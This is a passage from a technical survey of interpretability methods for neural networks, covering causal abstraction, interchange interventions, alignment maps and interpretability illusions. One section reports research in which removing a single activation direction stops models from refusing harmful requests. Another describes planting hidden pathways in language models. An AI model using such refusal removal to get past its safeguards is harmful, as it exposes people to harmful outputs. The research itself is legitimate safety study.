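The team also built networks for which no candidate was correct. In these, the pointer has a unit like the others, but the output does not depend on it. Information about the pointer reaches the output by a separate route. In the red and green version, the unit responds to the pointer's size and the separate route responds to its colour, so a probe of the unit would find information that the network does not use.

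The certificates for these networks were correct as long as the researchers only edited images. One candidate, whose pointer unit responds to colour, predicts the right output for every edited image, though for the wrong reason. The certificates began to fail when the researchers also intervened on the pointer unit, which every candidate treats as the switch between left and right.

In the earlier example of a red 7, green 2 and red 9, ISS may now test the left digit by turning the pointer's unit off instead of editing the 7. All the candidates imply that the output will then depend on the left digit, but in both of the following tests, run with the unit off, it still depends on the 9. When the 2 is turned red, the network outputs 1, which eliminates every candidate whose left unit stays off for a small red digit. When a large green digit replaces the 2, the network outputs 1 again, which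 leaves only a candidate whose left unit responds to either size or colour.

Turning the pointer's unit off and changing nothing else would have exposed the mistake. All the candidates predict that the network would then output 0, because the left digit is a small green 2, but it would still output 1. ISS never runs this intervention because it only runs those for which the candidates predict different outputs.

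In the continuous version with a limit of 1, 97 per cent of runs on such networks ended in a void certificate. Twenty randomly chosen interventions after each run refuted 69 per cent of these certificates and missed the rest. The number of checks needed depends on how often the remaining candidates are wrong. If they mispredict 5 per cent of permitted interventions, twenty random checks will all miss the error with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. About 60 checks would reduce that probability to 5 per cent.

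Choosing interventions at random from the start refuted all the candidates in 97 per cent of runs on these networks, but took about three times as much work as ISS. On networks that a candidate did describe, it took almost fifty times as much. Using ISS first and then many random checks is therefore a sensible compromise.

The team could list every candidate SCM because they had designed the networks with one unit per digit. In an ordinary network, researchers would first have to find an alignment, and they could not be sure that their list included the right SCM, as with the four proposals for Alpaca.

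### The minimum cost of a claim about mechanism

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, consider what a finite number of experiments can establish about how a network computes, when the outcome varies from one trial to the next. They define a certificate of level α as a rule that asserts a false claim with probability at most α. Its cost depends on the information distance D* between the network's actual mechanism θ and the nearest mechanism θ′ that would make the claim false:

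D*(θ) = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ under θ ‖ Pₐ under θ′)

Here a is a type of experiment, wₐ is the share of trials that use it, and Pₐ is the probability distribution of its outcomes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the average evidence per trial for θ over θ′. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because there may be no nearest mechanism among those that falsify the claim.) The researcher chooses the mix of experiments that provides the most evidence against the rival that is hardest to rule out.

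If D* is zero, no certificate can assert the claim with probability greater than α, however many trials it uses. D* is zero for the claim that a network relies on shape when the test images are colour-matched, because a network that relied on hue would give the same outputs. If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to eventually assert the claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average.

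Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of components gives the predicted answer more than 90 per cent of the time, and the true rate is 94 per cent. Then

D* = 0.94 ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.10) = 0.0102

and, with α = 0.05, the minimum is ln(20)/0.0102, or about 293 interventions. If the true rate is 92 per cent, the minimum is about 1,260, and at 91 per cent it is about 5,230. Halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the cost. The method that He and colleagues developed, which also has to find the right set among 42 candidates, needed four to five times the minimum in these three cases.

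### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

The researchers applied this to 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Each network had six hidden units and had learned to track, with 100 per cent accuracy, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of units for which interchange interventions gave the predicted answer more than 90 per cent of the time. This set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

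Language models varied in the same way. On IOI, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five models of the same design that differed only in their random starting point needed two each. These sets are much smaller than the published circuit of 26 heads because the test identifies only heads that are enough to change the answer when swapped at the last word. It does not cover how earlier heads identify the repeated name.

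The count also depends on the threshold. GPT-2's best three heads succeed 90.5 per cent of the time, just above the 90 per cent threshold, and GPT-2 would need four heads to reach 95 per cent. Certifying the claim about three heads took a median of about 94,000 interventions. The corresponding claim took 391 in one of the other models, whose best pair succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time.

The team then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights on IOI, multiple-choice questions and recalling capital cities. Before each audit, they recorded the claim and forecast how many interventions it would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the forecast range 89 per cent of the time, and every certified set passed a further test on new prompts.

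Showing that no smaller set of heads is enough takes far more interventions, because every smaller set has to be ruled out. For recalling capitals in the 3-billion-weight version of Qwen-2.5, it took 100 interventions to certify that three heads were enough and more than 331,000 to certify that no pair was. The 1.5-billion-weight version, which is just as accurate on this task, needs exactly two heads.

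Researchers more commonly test many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and report any that score above the threshold. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so this approach accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. None of 3,600 audits with the new method accepted such a claim.

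Certificates for sets of heads do not require a complete list of candidates, unlike those for the digit networks. Overlooking a good set of heads may prevent researchers from certifying a true claim, but it does not lead them to certify a false one. However, the conclusion is weaker, because a certificate that three heads are enough does not establish what the heads compute.

### Which conclusions each kind of evidence supports

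Joshi and colleagues sort such conclusions by the rungs of Pearl's ladder, using the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | Supported conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: a layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal can be read off this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes the refusal rate | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new attempts to evade refusal |
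| Counterfactual: on one prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have produced a refusal | The change would have caused refusal on that prompt | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

He and colleagues ran an experiment of the second kind on five models. Using 120 to 200 test requests per model, they certified that removing one direction from the activations prevents refusal of more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. On a larger set of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 65–91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent. They conclude that the refusals depend on one direction. By the standard in the table, the result supports the claim that removing this direction prevents refusal on requests like those tested. It does not show that the direction is the whole mechanism, or rule out that removing a different direction would work as well.

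This kind of overstatement may be common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. For example, researchers might show that a swap changes the output, then claim to have discovered "the" circuit. Joshi and colleagues judged a claim's strength by its verbs, so some of these cases may just be loose wording that specialists would not take literally.

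They also argue that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is too pessimistic for claims about activations, because researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt. The difficulty arises with claims about high-level variables. In the digit networks whose output does not depend on the pointer's unit, researchers can turn that unit off and see exactly what happens, but it would be wrong to describe the result as what the network would have done if it had treated the 7 as a small digit.

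## Untrained language models that pass the test

The digit networks needed only a trivial alignment map, because each digit had its own unit. For a language model, researchers have to learn the map, and they can choose how flexible to make it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that the scores depend heavily on that choice. Besides proving their theorem about unrestricted maps, they obtained perfect scores from language models whose weights were still random.

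### Three families of map

The team compared three families of map, each of which carries an assumption about how networks encode information.

| Alignment map | What it does to the activations | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Leaves them as they are | Each variable has its own neurons |
| Orthogonal matrix | Rotates them, as DAS does | Each variable has its own directions |
| Reversible network | Bends them in ways that it can undo | A variable may take any form |

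A reversible network is a neural network built so that its input can be recovered exactly from its output. Adding layers allows more complicated nonlinear transformations.

A small circuit adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows what bending adds. Suppose a network for the hierarchical equality task has two units, each +1 for True and −1 for False. The first, d1, records whether the first pair of objects matches. The second, d2, holds the final answer, which the network computes from all four objects in one step. The output copies d2 and ignores d1, and no unit records whether the second pair matches. Now re-express the two units as

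u = d1,  v = d1 × d2

This map is invertible, since d1 = u and d2 = u × v. The answer is True when both pairs match or neither does, so v is +1 exactly when the second pair matches. The new coordinates are therefore the tree model's two inner variables, Y1 and Y2.

If only the first pair matches in the base input, then d1 = 1, d2 = −1 and v = −1. Copying u = −1 from a source input whose first pair differs gives d2 = (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the network outputs True, as the tree model predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, so the IIA is perfect even though d1 has no effect on the output. No rotation can achieve this, because the same change in u has to raise d2 for some base inputs and lower it for others.

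### Any algorithm in any network

If a network meets the theorem's five conditions, then each SCM that solves the task has an alignment map under which it is a causal abstraction of the network. The abstraction covers the settings that real inputs can produce.

The copy model, whose inner variable holds the first object, illustrates the proof. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, numbered 1 to 81. Suppose that some layer of the network has different activations for every input, and let the map give input n the coordinates (n, n). Take (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), number 2, as the base, and (square, square, triangle, triangle), number 37, as the source. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (37, 2). No input produces that combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The copy model predicts True for this swap, so we pick activations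 on which the network answers True. To match the tree model, which predicts False, we would pick activations on which the network answers False.

We then do the same for all 6,480 mixed pairs, using different activations each time so that the map stays invertible. The finished map is a lookup table of the algorithm's predictions, and it only requires that the rest of the network produce each answer for some activations. For SCMs with variables in several layers, the proof goes through the layers in order, keeping a spare coordinate at each step to preserve the information needed later.

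The five conditions are:

1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends.
2. No layer has the same activations for two different inputs.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer, with no ties.
4. The network has a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The first condition holds for texts and digital images, though not for inputs that can be any real number. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, because some words may never be the top choice, whatever the activations, but this seems rare in practice. Current networks are large enough to meet the fourth for most reasonable algorithms.

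The second condition matters most because the theorem does not apply to networks that discard information, such as the hand-built equality network. This network's four hidden units are all 0 for both (square, square, triangle, triangle) and four triangles. With the same base as above, the copy model predicts True when the first input is the source and False when the second is. The two sources supply identical activations, so no map can match both predictions.

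Real networks seem to discard much less information. Sutter's team proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely has different activations for every text, assuming arithmetic without rounding. For small trained networks, they instead tested this empirically and found no duplicate activations among 1.28 million inputs in any of ten repetitions.

### Small networks, with and without training

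The team first repeated the equality experiment, training the maps on 1.28 million swaps and testing them on 10,000 new ones. The tree model's IIA fell in the deeper layers when the maps were rotations, as it had in the original DAS study. It was nearly perfect in every layer when the maps were reversible networks, which removed the evidence that the tree model describes only an early stage of the computation. The most complex maps scored over 80 per cent even on networks with random weights. As training proceeded, simpler maps gradually reached similar scores.

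The copy model stayed near 50 per cent with all three families, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. To find out why, the team looked at scores on the training swaps. A reversible network scored over 99 per cent when trained on 1,000 swaps but never passed 55 per cent with 1.28 million, apparently because it could memorise only a small lookup table.

The trained equality network also makes the first object hard to read. It keeps the information but squeezes together inputs that it treats alike. By the third layer, the distance between the two most similar inputs in a large sample had shrunk from 0.085 to 0.0003, while the smallest distance between inputs with different answers had shrunk only from 0.17 to 0.09.

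The contrast between the tree and copy models, which was the best evidence in the original study, therefore remains with the more flexible maps. But it is now weaker evidence, because the tree model also scores well on untrained networks. Part of the contrast must come from how easily a map can fit each algorithm.

A second task gives a clearer result because the team knew which algorithm each network followed. Let A, B and C stand for whether each of three pairs of objects matches. The answer is True if B is true and at least one of A and C is true. One SCM computes "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either holds. The other computes "A or C", then checks whether both that and B hold. The team used interchange intervention training to train one network to implement the first SCM and another to implement the second.

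With rotations, the SCM built into each network scored essentially 100 per cent, while the other SCM scored about 75 per cent in the first network and 65 per cent in the second. With reversible networks in place of rotations, both SCMs scored almost perfectly in both of the tested networks, so the scores could no longer be used to identify which algorithm had been built in.

### Language models that never learned the task

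For indirect object identification (IOI), the team used an SCM with one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. If so, the answer is the second name; otherwise, it is the first. They tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights, swapping half the coordinates of a middle layer. Only the two larger models ever learn the task.

When the map was a reversible network, all four models had perfect IIA before any training. After training, the two small models scored somewhat lower. A suggested explanation is that small models' activations end up pointing in similar directions, which makes the relevant information harder to extract.

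The largest model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. The team tested it at several stages with maps of different complexity.

| Alignment map | When IIA was perfect or nearly so |
|---|---|
| Reversible, 8 layers | At every stage, including random weights |
| Reversible, 4 layers | At most stages, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Reversible, 1 or 2 layers | Only later in training |
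| Rotation | Approximately, at the end of training |

When the team repeated the experiment on five other training runs of this model, most gave the same result. In one run, the team found no alignment even with a reversible network, although the model had learned the task. The team attributes this to poor training of the map, so a low score with a flexible map is no more conclusive than a high one.

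The untrained models pass the test even though they violate the theorem's fifth condition. The theorem is about full causal abstraction, which also requires the network to give the SCM's answer without an intervention. An alignment map can't change the network's answer in that case, because translating activations into new coordinates and back leaves them unchanged. IIA covers only swaps, nearly all of them between different sentences. A swap produces new activations, and a suitable map can make these lead to the right name.

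Some of these swaps should not change the correct answer. If the giver is the first person named in both sentences, the SCM predicts the base sentence's usual answer. An untrained model may get that sentence wrong on its own but right after the swap, so the map has supplied the answer. Comparing IIA with ordinary accuracy exposes such cases. *MIB*'s policy of studying networks that already perform a task well would exclude them, but the theorem would still apply, because it concerns networks that solve the task.

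### An old argument about computation

Philosophers had a similar dispute before anyone tested language models this way. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, under a loose enough definition, physical systems trivially implement computations. Suppose a program passes through states A, B and A again, and a rock in the sun passes through three temperatures. If we label the first and third temperatures A and the second B, the rock has run the program under such a definition.

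David Chalmers replied to Putnam and Searle that a system implements a computation only if it has separate parts that affect one another as the parts of the computation do. The system's parts must also do this in situations that did not actually occur. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise. Geiger, Harding and Icard read Sutter's theorem as a stronger triviality argument because it leads to much the same conclusion as Putnam's and Searle's arguments, even under the causal conditions that were supposed to block that conclusion.

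They accept the conclusion and are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if a map gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such statement explains the network's behaviour. In their view, an explanatory algorithm also has to help predict how the network will handle new inputs, as in their example of the child and the arrows, or how it will respond to further training.

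The two-unit circuit, for example, implements the tree model under the right map, but it has no separate comparison of the second pair that it could reuse for a new kind of object. Someone who used the tree model to predict how the circuit would handle arrows instead of shapes could easily be wrong.

For the tree model and for IOI, reversible networks learned maps that worked on random weights. Geiger, Harding and Icard also note that the maps were strikingly hard to find and that even reversible networks could not learn them, but that is true only of the copy model. The triviality problem therefore arises in practice, and their answer to it has to depend on prediction.

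### New inputs and new names

One way to apply that answer is to test a map on inputs that weren't used to train it, but the ordinary version of this test is too weak. Untrained equality networks still scored over 80 per cent when tested on new random vectors. The IOI test sentences were also new, although they used the same names as the training sentences.

When the team used different names for training and testing, the 410-million-weight model with random weights failed, even with a complex map. The trained model still scored perfectly when the map was a reversible network, and fairly high when it was a rotation. This is the paper's best evidence that a flexible map can still distinguish a network that has learned a task from one that has not.

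The results on the two tasks probably differ because the map has to learn different things. An untrained language model represents each name by an arbitrary vector, so a map can succeed by memorising the names in its training set. In the equality task no vector recurs, so a map that scores well must have learned something general about comparing vectors. If so, testing on new inputs can reveal that a map has memorised its examples, but not that it has learned to do part of the task itself.

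### Linear maps can connect unrelated directions

Many researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. The IOI results give this restriction some support, since the rotation's score rose roughly as the model's accuracy rose. But the score was sometimes higher than the accuracy, so even a rotation may learn some of the task.

Allowing only linear maps could also hide real variables. Other researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, so it is unclear how much a linear map would miss.

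Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can invent variables too. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject and connects to nothing. Call its value g, with −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. Another direction, n, controls the verb, and the model writes "are" if n is positive and "is" if it is negative. All the sentences have singular subjects, so n is −1. Now choose the coordinates

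u = g,  v = n − g

which one can undo with g = u and n = v + u. A sentence about a man has u = −1 and v = 0. Copying u = 1 from a sentence about a woman gives n = 0 + 1 = 1, and the model writes "are". It appears to follow a rule that women take plural verbs, although the gender neuron has no effect on anything. (Without a swap, the model still writes "is" for both sentences.)

A rotation does not quite work in this example. It can carry at most half of the difference in g over to n, which raises n from −1 to 0, exactly on the boundary. If n had started at −0.5, a rotation would have worked. The paper proves a general version for linear maps. It requires one direction that cleanly separates two groups of inputs and another that can be used to change the output. A similar theorem for rotations needs stricter conditions.

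Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature and found two in real models. Their maps applied a rotation and then an unrestricted linear map on only two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, one such map made the verb depend on the subject's gender. In Llama-3.1-8B, another produced a carry variable for two-digit addition, which rotations had only partially located in *MIB*.

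Two checks suggest that Llama does not use this carry. Removing both coordinates lowered its addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random ones left it at 99.1. This is not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The second check is stronger evidence, because it showed that the direction that distinguishes sums with a carry could also be used to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carry should do. The link between the carry and the number 10 therefore came from the map. Llama may still have a real carry variable elsewhere, but a high score from a map like this would not be evidence of one.

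The weakest part of the argument is its definition of a parasite feature as one that joins two directions that are causally independent in the network. The paper acknowledges that it uses "causally independent" informally. Independence is easy to judge for gender and verb number, which are unrelated in English, but harder to judge for variables that might be connected.

### What controls can rule out

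Testing an untrained copy of the network shows how much of a score comes from the map alone. In the IOI experiment, the eight-layer map scored about the same on the 410-million-weight model before and after training, so its perfect score is no evidence about what the model learned. The rotation scored much higher after training, which is evidence that training changed something relevant.

This control might not catch a parasite feature, which can use directions that a model learned in training. To catch one, researchers also need to test rival algorithms, as the Alpaca study did, and should include some as absurd as the rule about women and plural verbs.

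### The price of a complicated map

Researchers had already argued about similar questions when probes were their main tool. A probe can find information that a network never uses, and a powerful enough probe can also learn to compute a property that the network never computes.

Several researchers proposed ways to correct for a probe's power. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested accounting for how much a probe can memorise. In 2020 Tiago Pimentel and colleagues measured accuracy against complexity, while Elena Voita and Ivan Titov used description length, which reflects both how well a probe extracts a property and how much effort that takes. None of these proposals settled the matter. Interventions seemed to avoid the problem because they test whether a network uses information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that they face the same problem, with the complexity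 of the map in place of the complexity of the probe. It advises deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to think that the variables are linear.

Some comparisons can be made without agreeing on how to weigh a map's complexity against its fit. In the largest IOI model, a nearly perfect score required a deep reversible network as the map at the start of training, one or two layers later on, and little more than a rotation at the end. The task and the SCM stayed the same, so the model must have come to do more of the computation itself. Choosing between two SCMs for the same network is harder, because one may fit better only with a more complicated map, and nobody has a principled way to weigh the better fit against the added complexity.

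Recent papers restrict their methods to address this problem but do not claim to have solved it. Sun and Toneva use only linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector, which would rule out the map in the gender example. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) gives each high-level variable its own set of low-level ones, penalises maps that treat causal influences as absent, and intervenes on several variables at once. It acknowledges that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

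*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* learns the high-level SCM from low-level measurements instead of proposing it in advance, so there are no predictions for a map to memorise. It relies on the low-rank assumption. For example, if three neurons each affect the same three others, one intermediate factor can replace all nine arrows. To make the factors unique, the method also assumes that each has "anchors", low-level variables that connect to that factor alone. It therefore makes assumptions about how activations influence each other rather than how they encode variables. The paper confirms the theory on simulated systems with known answers. It also tries the method on a neural network that does arithmetic, but without a known causal model to compare the result with.

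## Learned interventions that change the answer more than the network does

In its simplest form, DAS learns a single direction, which gives it far less flexibility than learning a reversible network would. Even so, replacing the activation's component along that direction with its value from the source run often changes the network's output more than copying the entire activation vector from that run. This is puzzling if a larger effect means that more of the computation passes through that direction, because the entire vector includes that component.

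### A pathway that is normally silent

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, traced one such case in GPT-2 small to a pathway that the network normally leaves inactive. They illustrate the idea with a network that copies a number x to its output y:

h1 = x,  h2 = 0,  h3 = x,  y = 2 × h2 + h3

The output ignores h1, and h2 could change the output but never varies, so x affects the output only through h3. Suppose x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source. The two runs then differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, and a swap along the direction that mixes h1 and h2 equally adds 2 to each. The hidden units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap produced the right answer by changing h2 while leaving h3 at 1, so the result wrongly suggests that the network stores x along the swapped direction.

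They call this an interpretability illusion, and looked for it in indirect object identification (IOI). They trained DAS to reverse the signal about whether the subject came first or second, in an MLP between the subject-inhibition heads and the name movers. For comparison, they did the same in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the average percentage by which each swap reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name. A value above 100 means the preference reversed on average.

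| Swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the site | −8 | 123.6 |
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |

Copying the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, while copying only the learned direction nearly halved it. At least 2,304 of the MLP's 3,072 hidden dimensions cannot affect its output, and most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in them. In the residual stream, removing the part of the learned direction that the name movers do not read made little difference. They regard the residual-stream direction as faithful to the network's computation, though copying it also has a larger effect than copying the whole residual stream.

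They considered another explanation, in which the MLP carries two real signals that normally cancel, and the swap separates them. They think this is unlikely because strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly, and because they found similar directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first argue that h3 in the small network would also fail the test of removing the disconnected part, although everyone agrees that h3 carries the number. h3 is the direction (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When only this part is used, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so 80 per cent of the effect is lost.

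This argument depends on how the remaining part is scaled. Makelov and colleagues swap along the whole line through it, which amounts to stretching (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one. The output is then 5, so the full effect is kept. But the misleading direction also passes this version of the test, because in a network with one output the remaining part always points along the output weights. Without the stretching, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the correct one. Neither version can tell the correct direction from the misleading one here, so results from the small network are poor evidence of how well the test works on GPT-2.

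Wu and colleagues' objections to the measurements are stronger. The learned MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2 per cent of swaps, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage reduction in the network's preference for one name can mean very little. If a network gives one name a probability of 0.505 and the other 0.495, moving the first to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so three with effects of this size would together change the answer.

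In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues learned directions that made a larger GPT-2 model give wrong answers, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way only has to fit an SCM that always returns the source's answer, and that such an SCM explains nothing about how the network recalls facts.

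The two teams still disagree about how common such cases are and what a well-documented one would mean. Wu and colleagues would regard it as evidence of latent causal structure, which is reasonable if the claim is about what a network can be made to do. But the −8 for the whole MLP is good evidence against the claim that GPT-2 normally uses this MLP to pass on the name's position.

### Adding up the parts

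Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the dispute into a measurement by asking how much of a learned effect the network produces by itself. Write h_b and h_s for the activations in the base and source runs. A subspace swap replaces h_b with

h_new = h_b + P Pᵀ (h_s − h_b)

The columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors, and P Pᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. If they span the whole space, the formula gives h_s, which is whole-state patching. Whole-state patching has no learned parameters, so its effect can come only from what the network computed at that site.

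Suppose a state has two coordinates, h1 and h2, which are both 0 in the base and 1 in the source. Let z = 3 × h1 − 2 × h2 measure how strongly the output favours the source's answer over the base's.

| Copied from the source | Change in z |
|---|---|
| h1 only | +3 |
| h2 only | −2 |
| Both | +1 |

Copying h1 alone has three times the effect of copying the whole state, because copying the whole state also copies h2, which partly cancels h1's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that in any network, the effects of perpendicular parts likewise add up to the effect of the whole to first order, that is, as long as the output responds roughly linearly to the swap. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the combined effect of the remaining parts is negative.

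The opposition between h1 and h2 depends on the choice of axes, so it does not establish that h2 is a mechanism that opposes h1. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, one of them runs from the base state (0, 0) towards the source state (1, 1). Swapping along that axis gives the full +1, and swapping along the other gives 0 because the two states do not differ there. The opposition disappears even though the network and the inputs have not changed.

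A method that rewards large effects will not choose these neutral axes. If w is the gradient of z with respect to the coordinates, and Δ = h_s − h_b, the largest first-order effect of any single direction for one pair is

½ × (w · Δ + |w| × |Δ|)

In the example this is ½ × (1 + 5.10) = 3.05, slightly more than h1 achieves. The possible excess grows with the angle θ between w and Δ. The best direction has ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole state. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state before the output, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

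### Two published results

The same excess appears in a published benchmark, *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024). The paper compares seven ways of finding a direction in Pythia models, using 29 tasks that mostly test English grammar. For example, the base "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and the source "The authors near the senators" with "are". The score is the logarithm of an odds ratio. If the odds are 9 to 1 for "is" before the swap and 4 to 1 for "are" after it, the score is log(9 × 4) = 3.6.

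DAS scored far higher than the other methods, with 9.95 on the largest model compared with 3.42 for a probe. Arora and colleagues warned that DAS is powerful enough to produce arbitrary mappings from inputs to outputs. When they adjusted for performance on a control task with arbitrary labels, the probe scored higher on that model, with 3.79 compared with 2.48 for DAS.

Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by those for whole-state patching, a baseline in the benchmark. The median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1, depending on model size. They also found that the released code mixed up the token positions of the base and the source, which affected 19 of the tasks. Correcting this in the five smallest models raised the scores of a simple method, which uses the difference between the average activations of two classes, almost to the level of whole-state patching on those tasks.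 Retrained DAS still had a median effect 1.9 to 3.7 times that of whole-state patching, so the error had not caused DAS's larger effect.

The other published result is less secure. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues reported that one learned direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8 per cent on a scale where whole-state patching scores exactly 100. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code with three random starts, they got 114.7 per cent, with an uncertainty range from 85.0 to 137.4, so the direction may not outscore whole-state patching. The code also trained the direction only at the adjective but scored it at every position, so training did not optimise for the effect that the score measures.

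### Changing only the training objective

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the SCM's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with a squared error, which is smallest when the swap has an effect of a chosen size and rises if the effect is larger. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion weights, and started both versions of DAS from the same random directions.

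The first test used the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. When trained with cross-entropy, the learned direction had a median of 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect, depending on the model. When trained with squared error to match the whole-state effect, it typically came within about 3 per cent of it. Since the network, the data and the starting points were the same, the objective must account for most of the excess.

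A second difference between base and source could instead explain the excess. In *CausalGym*'s agreement tasks, the subject often changes from one noun to another as well as from singular to plural. If the change of noun partly offset the effect of the change in number, swapping a direction that carried only number would rightly change the output more than swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore built pairs in which only the number changes, and DAS still had a larger effect than swapping the whole state in all 84 combinations of model and task.

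Earlier in a network, most sites produce only part of the total effect of changing the input. In six small models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. For example, in a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished", copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 of a small Qwen model produced 9 per cent of the total effect, while the learned direction produced 86 per cent. Training with squared error to match the total effect still gave too large an effect at most sites, because that target was larger than the effect the site produces. Using the site's own whole-state effect as the target brought the learned effect close to that value.

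Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. A learned direction can make later positions attend more to the altered site than they would after whole-state patching. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their base-run values, the effect at "cherished" fell from 86 to 9 per cent. Across all sites, fixing the weights removed 58 per cent of the total excess but only 10 per cent of the total whole-state effect.

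### Why counting right answers can hide the excess

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) records which of two answers the network gives after an intervention, but not the margin between them. Suppose z is −2 on the base input, so the network gives the base's answer. Patching the whole state raises z by 5, to 3, and patching a learned direction raises it by 12, to 10. IIA counts both results as correct, though the second effect is more than twice the first.

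Accuracy can reveal that DAS has a larger effect than whole-state patching when whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong. At the last state before the output, DAS had the larger effect in 1,103 combinations of model and task, and its accuracy was significantly higher in 555 of them. In 317 of the rest, both methods got every pair right, so accuracy could not show any difference. Two directions with perfect IIA can therefore differ greatly in how much of their effect the network would produce by itself.

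### States that no input produces

A swap can also create activations that never occur when the network runs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that this is common for DAS and several other methods. It is often harmless, because later layers ignore the difference, but the paper constructs a case in which it is not. One unit in a small circuit computes

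max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

and is 0 for every natural state of two classes, A and B. The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5). Adding the difference between them to the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit's value is 0.5. The circuit now answers A, but only because of a unit that no natural A state activates.

The paper's remedy is a training term that pulls each swapped state towards natural states with the intended values. On an artificial task, training with this term alone reduced a measure of the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99 per cent in both cases. According to the paper, a smaller distance does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

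In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) confirmed that distance from natural activations is a poor warning sign. They planted hidden pathways in four pretrained language models. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention activates them, so the models' ordinary answers do not change. Disabling the pathways shows which interventions depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than other successful swaps.

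DAS readily used these planted pathways. Three of the four kinds push individual neurons outside their normal range. When one of these three kinds was present during training, 81–100 per cent of DAS's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on it. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, where the network's own signal is strong, the share was at most 7 per cent. Penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share on GPT-2's pronoun task from nearly all to less than 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent.

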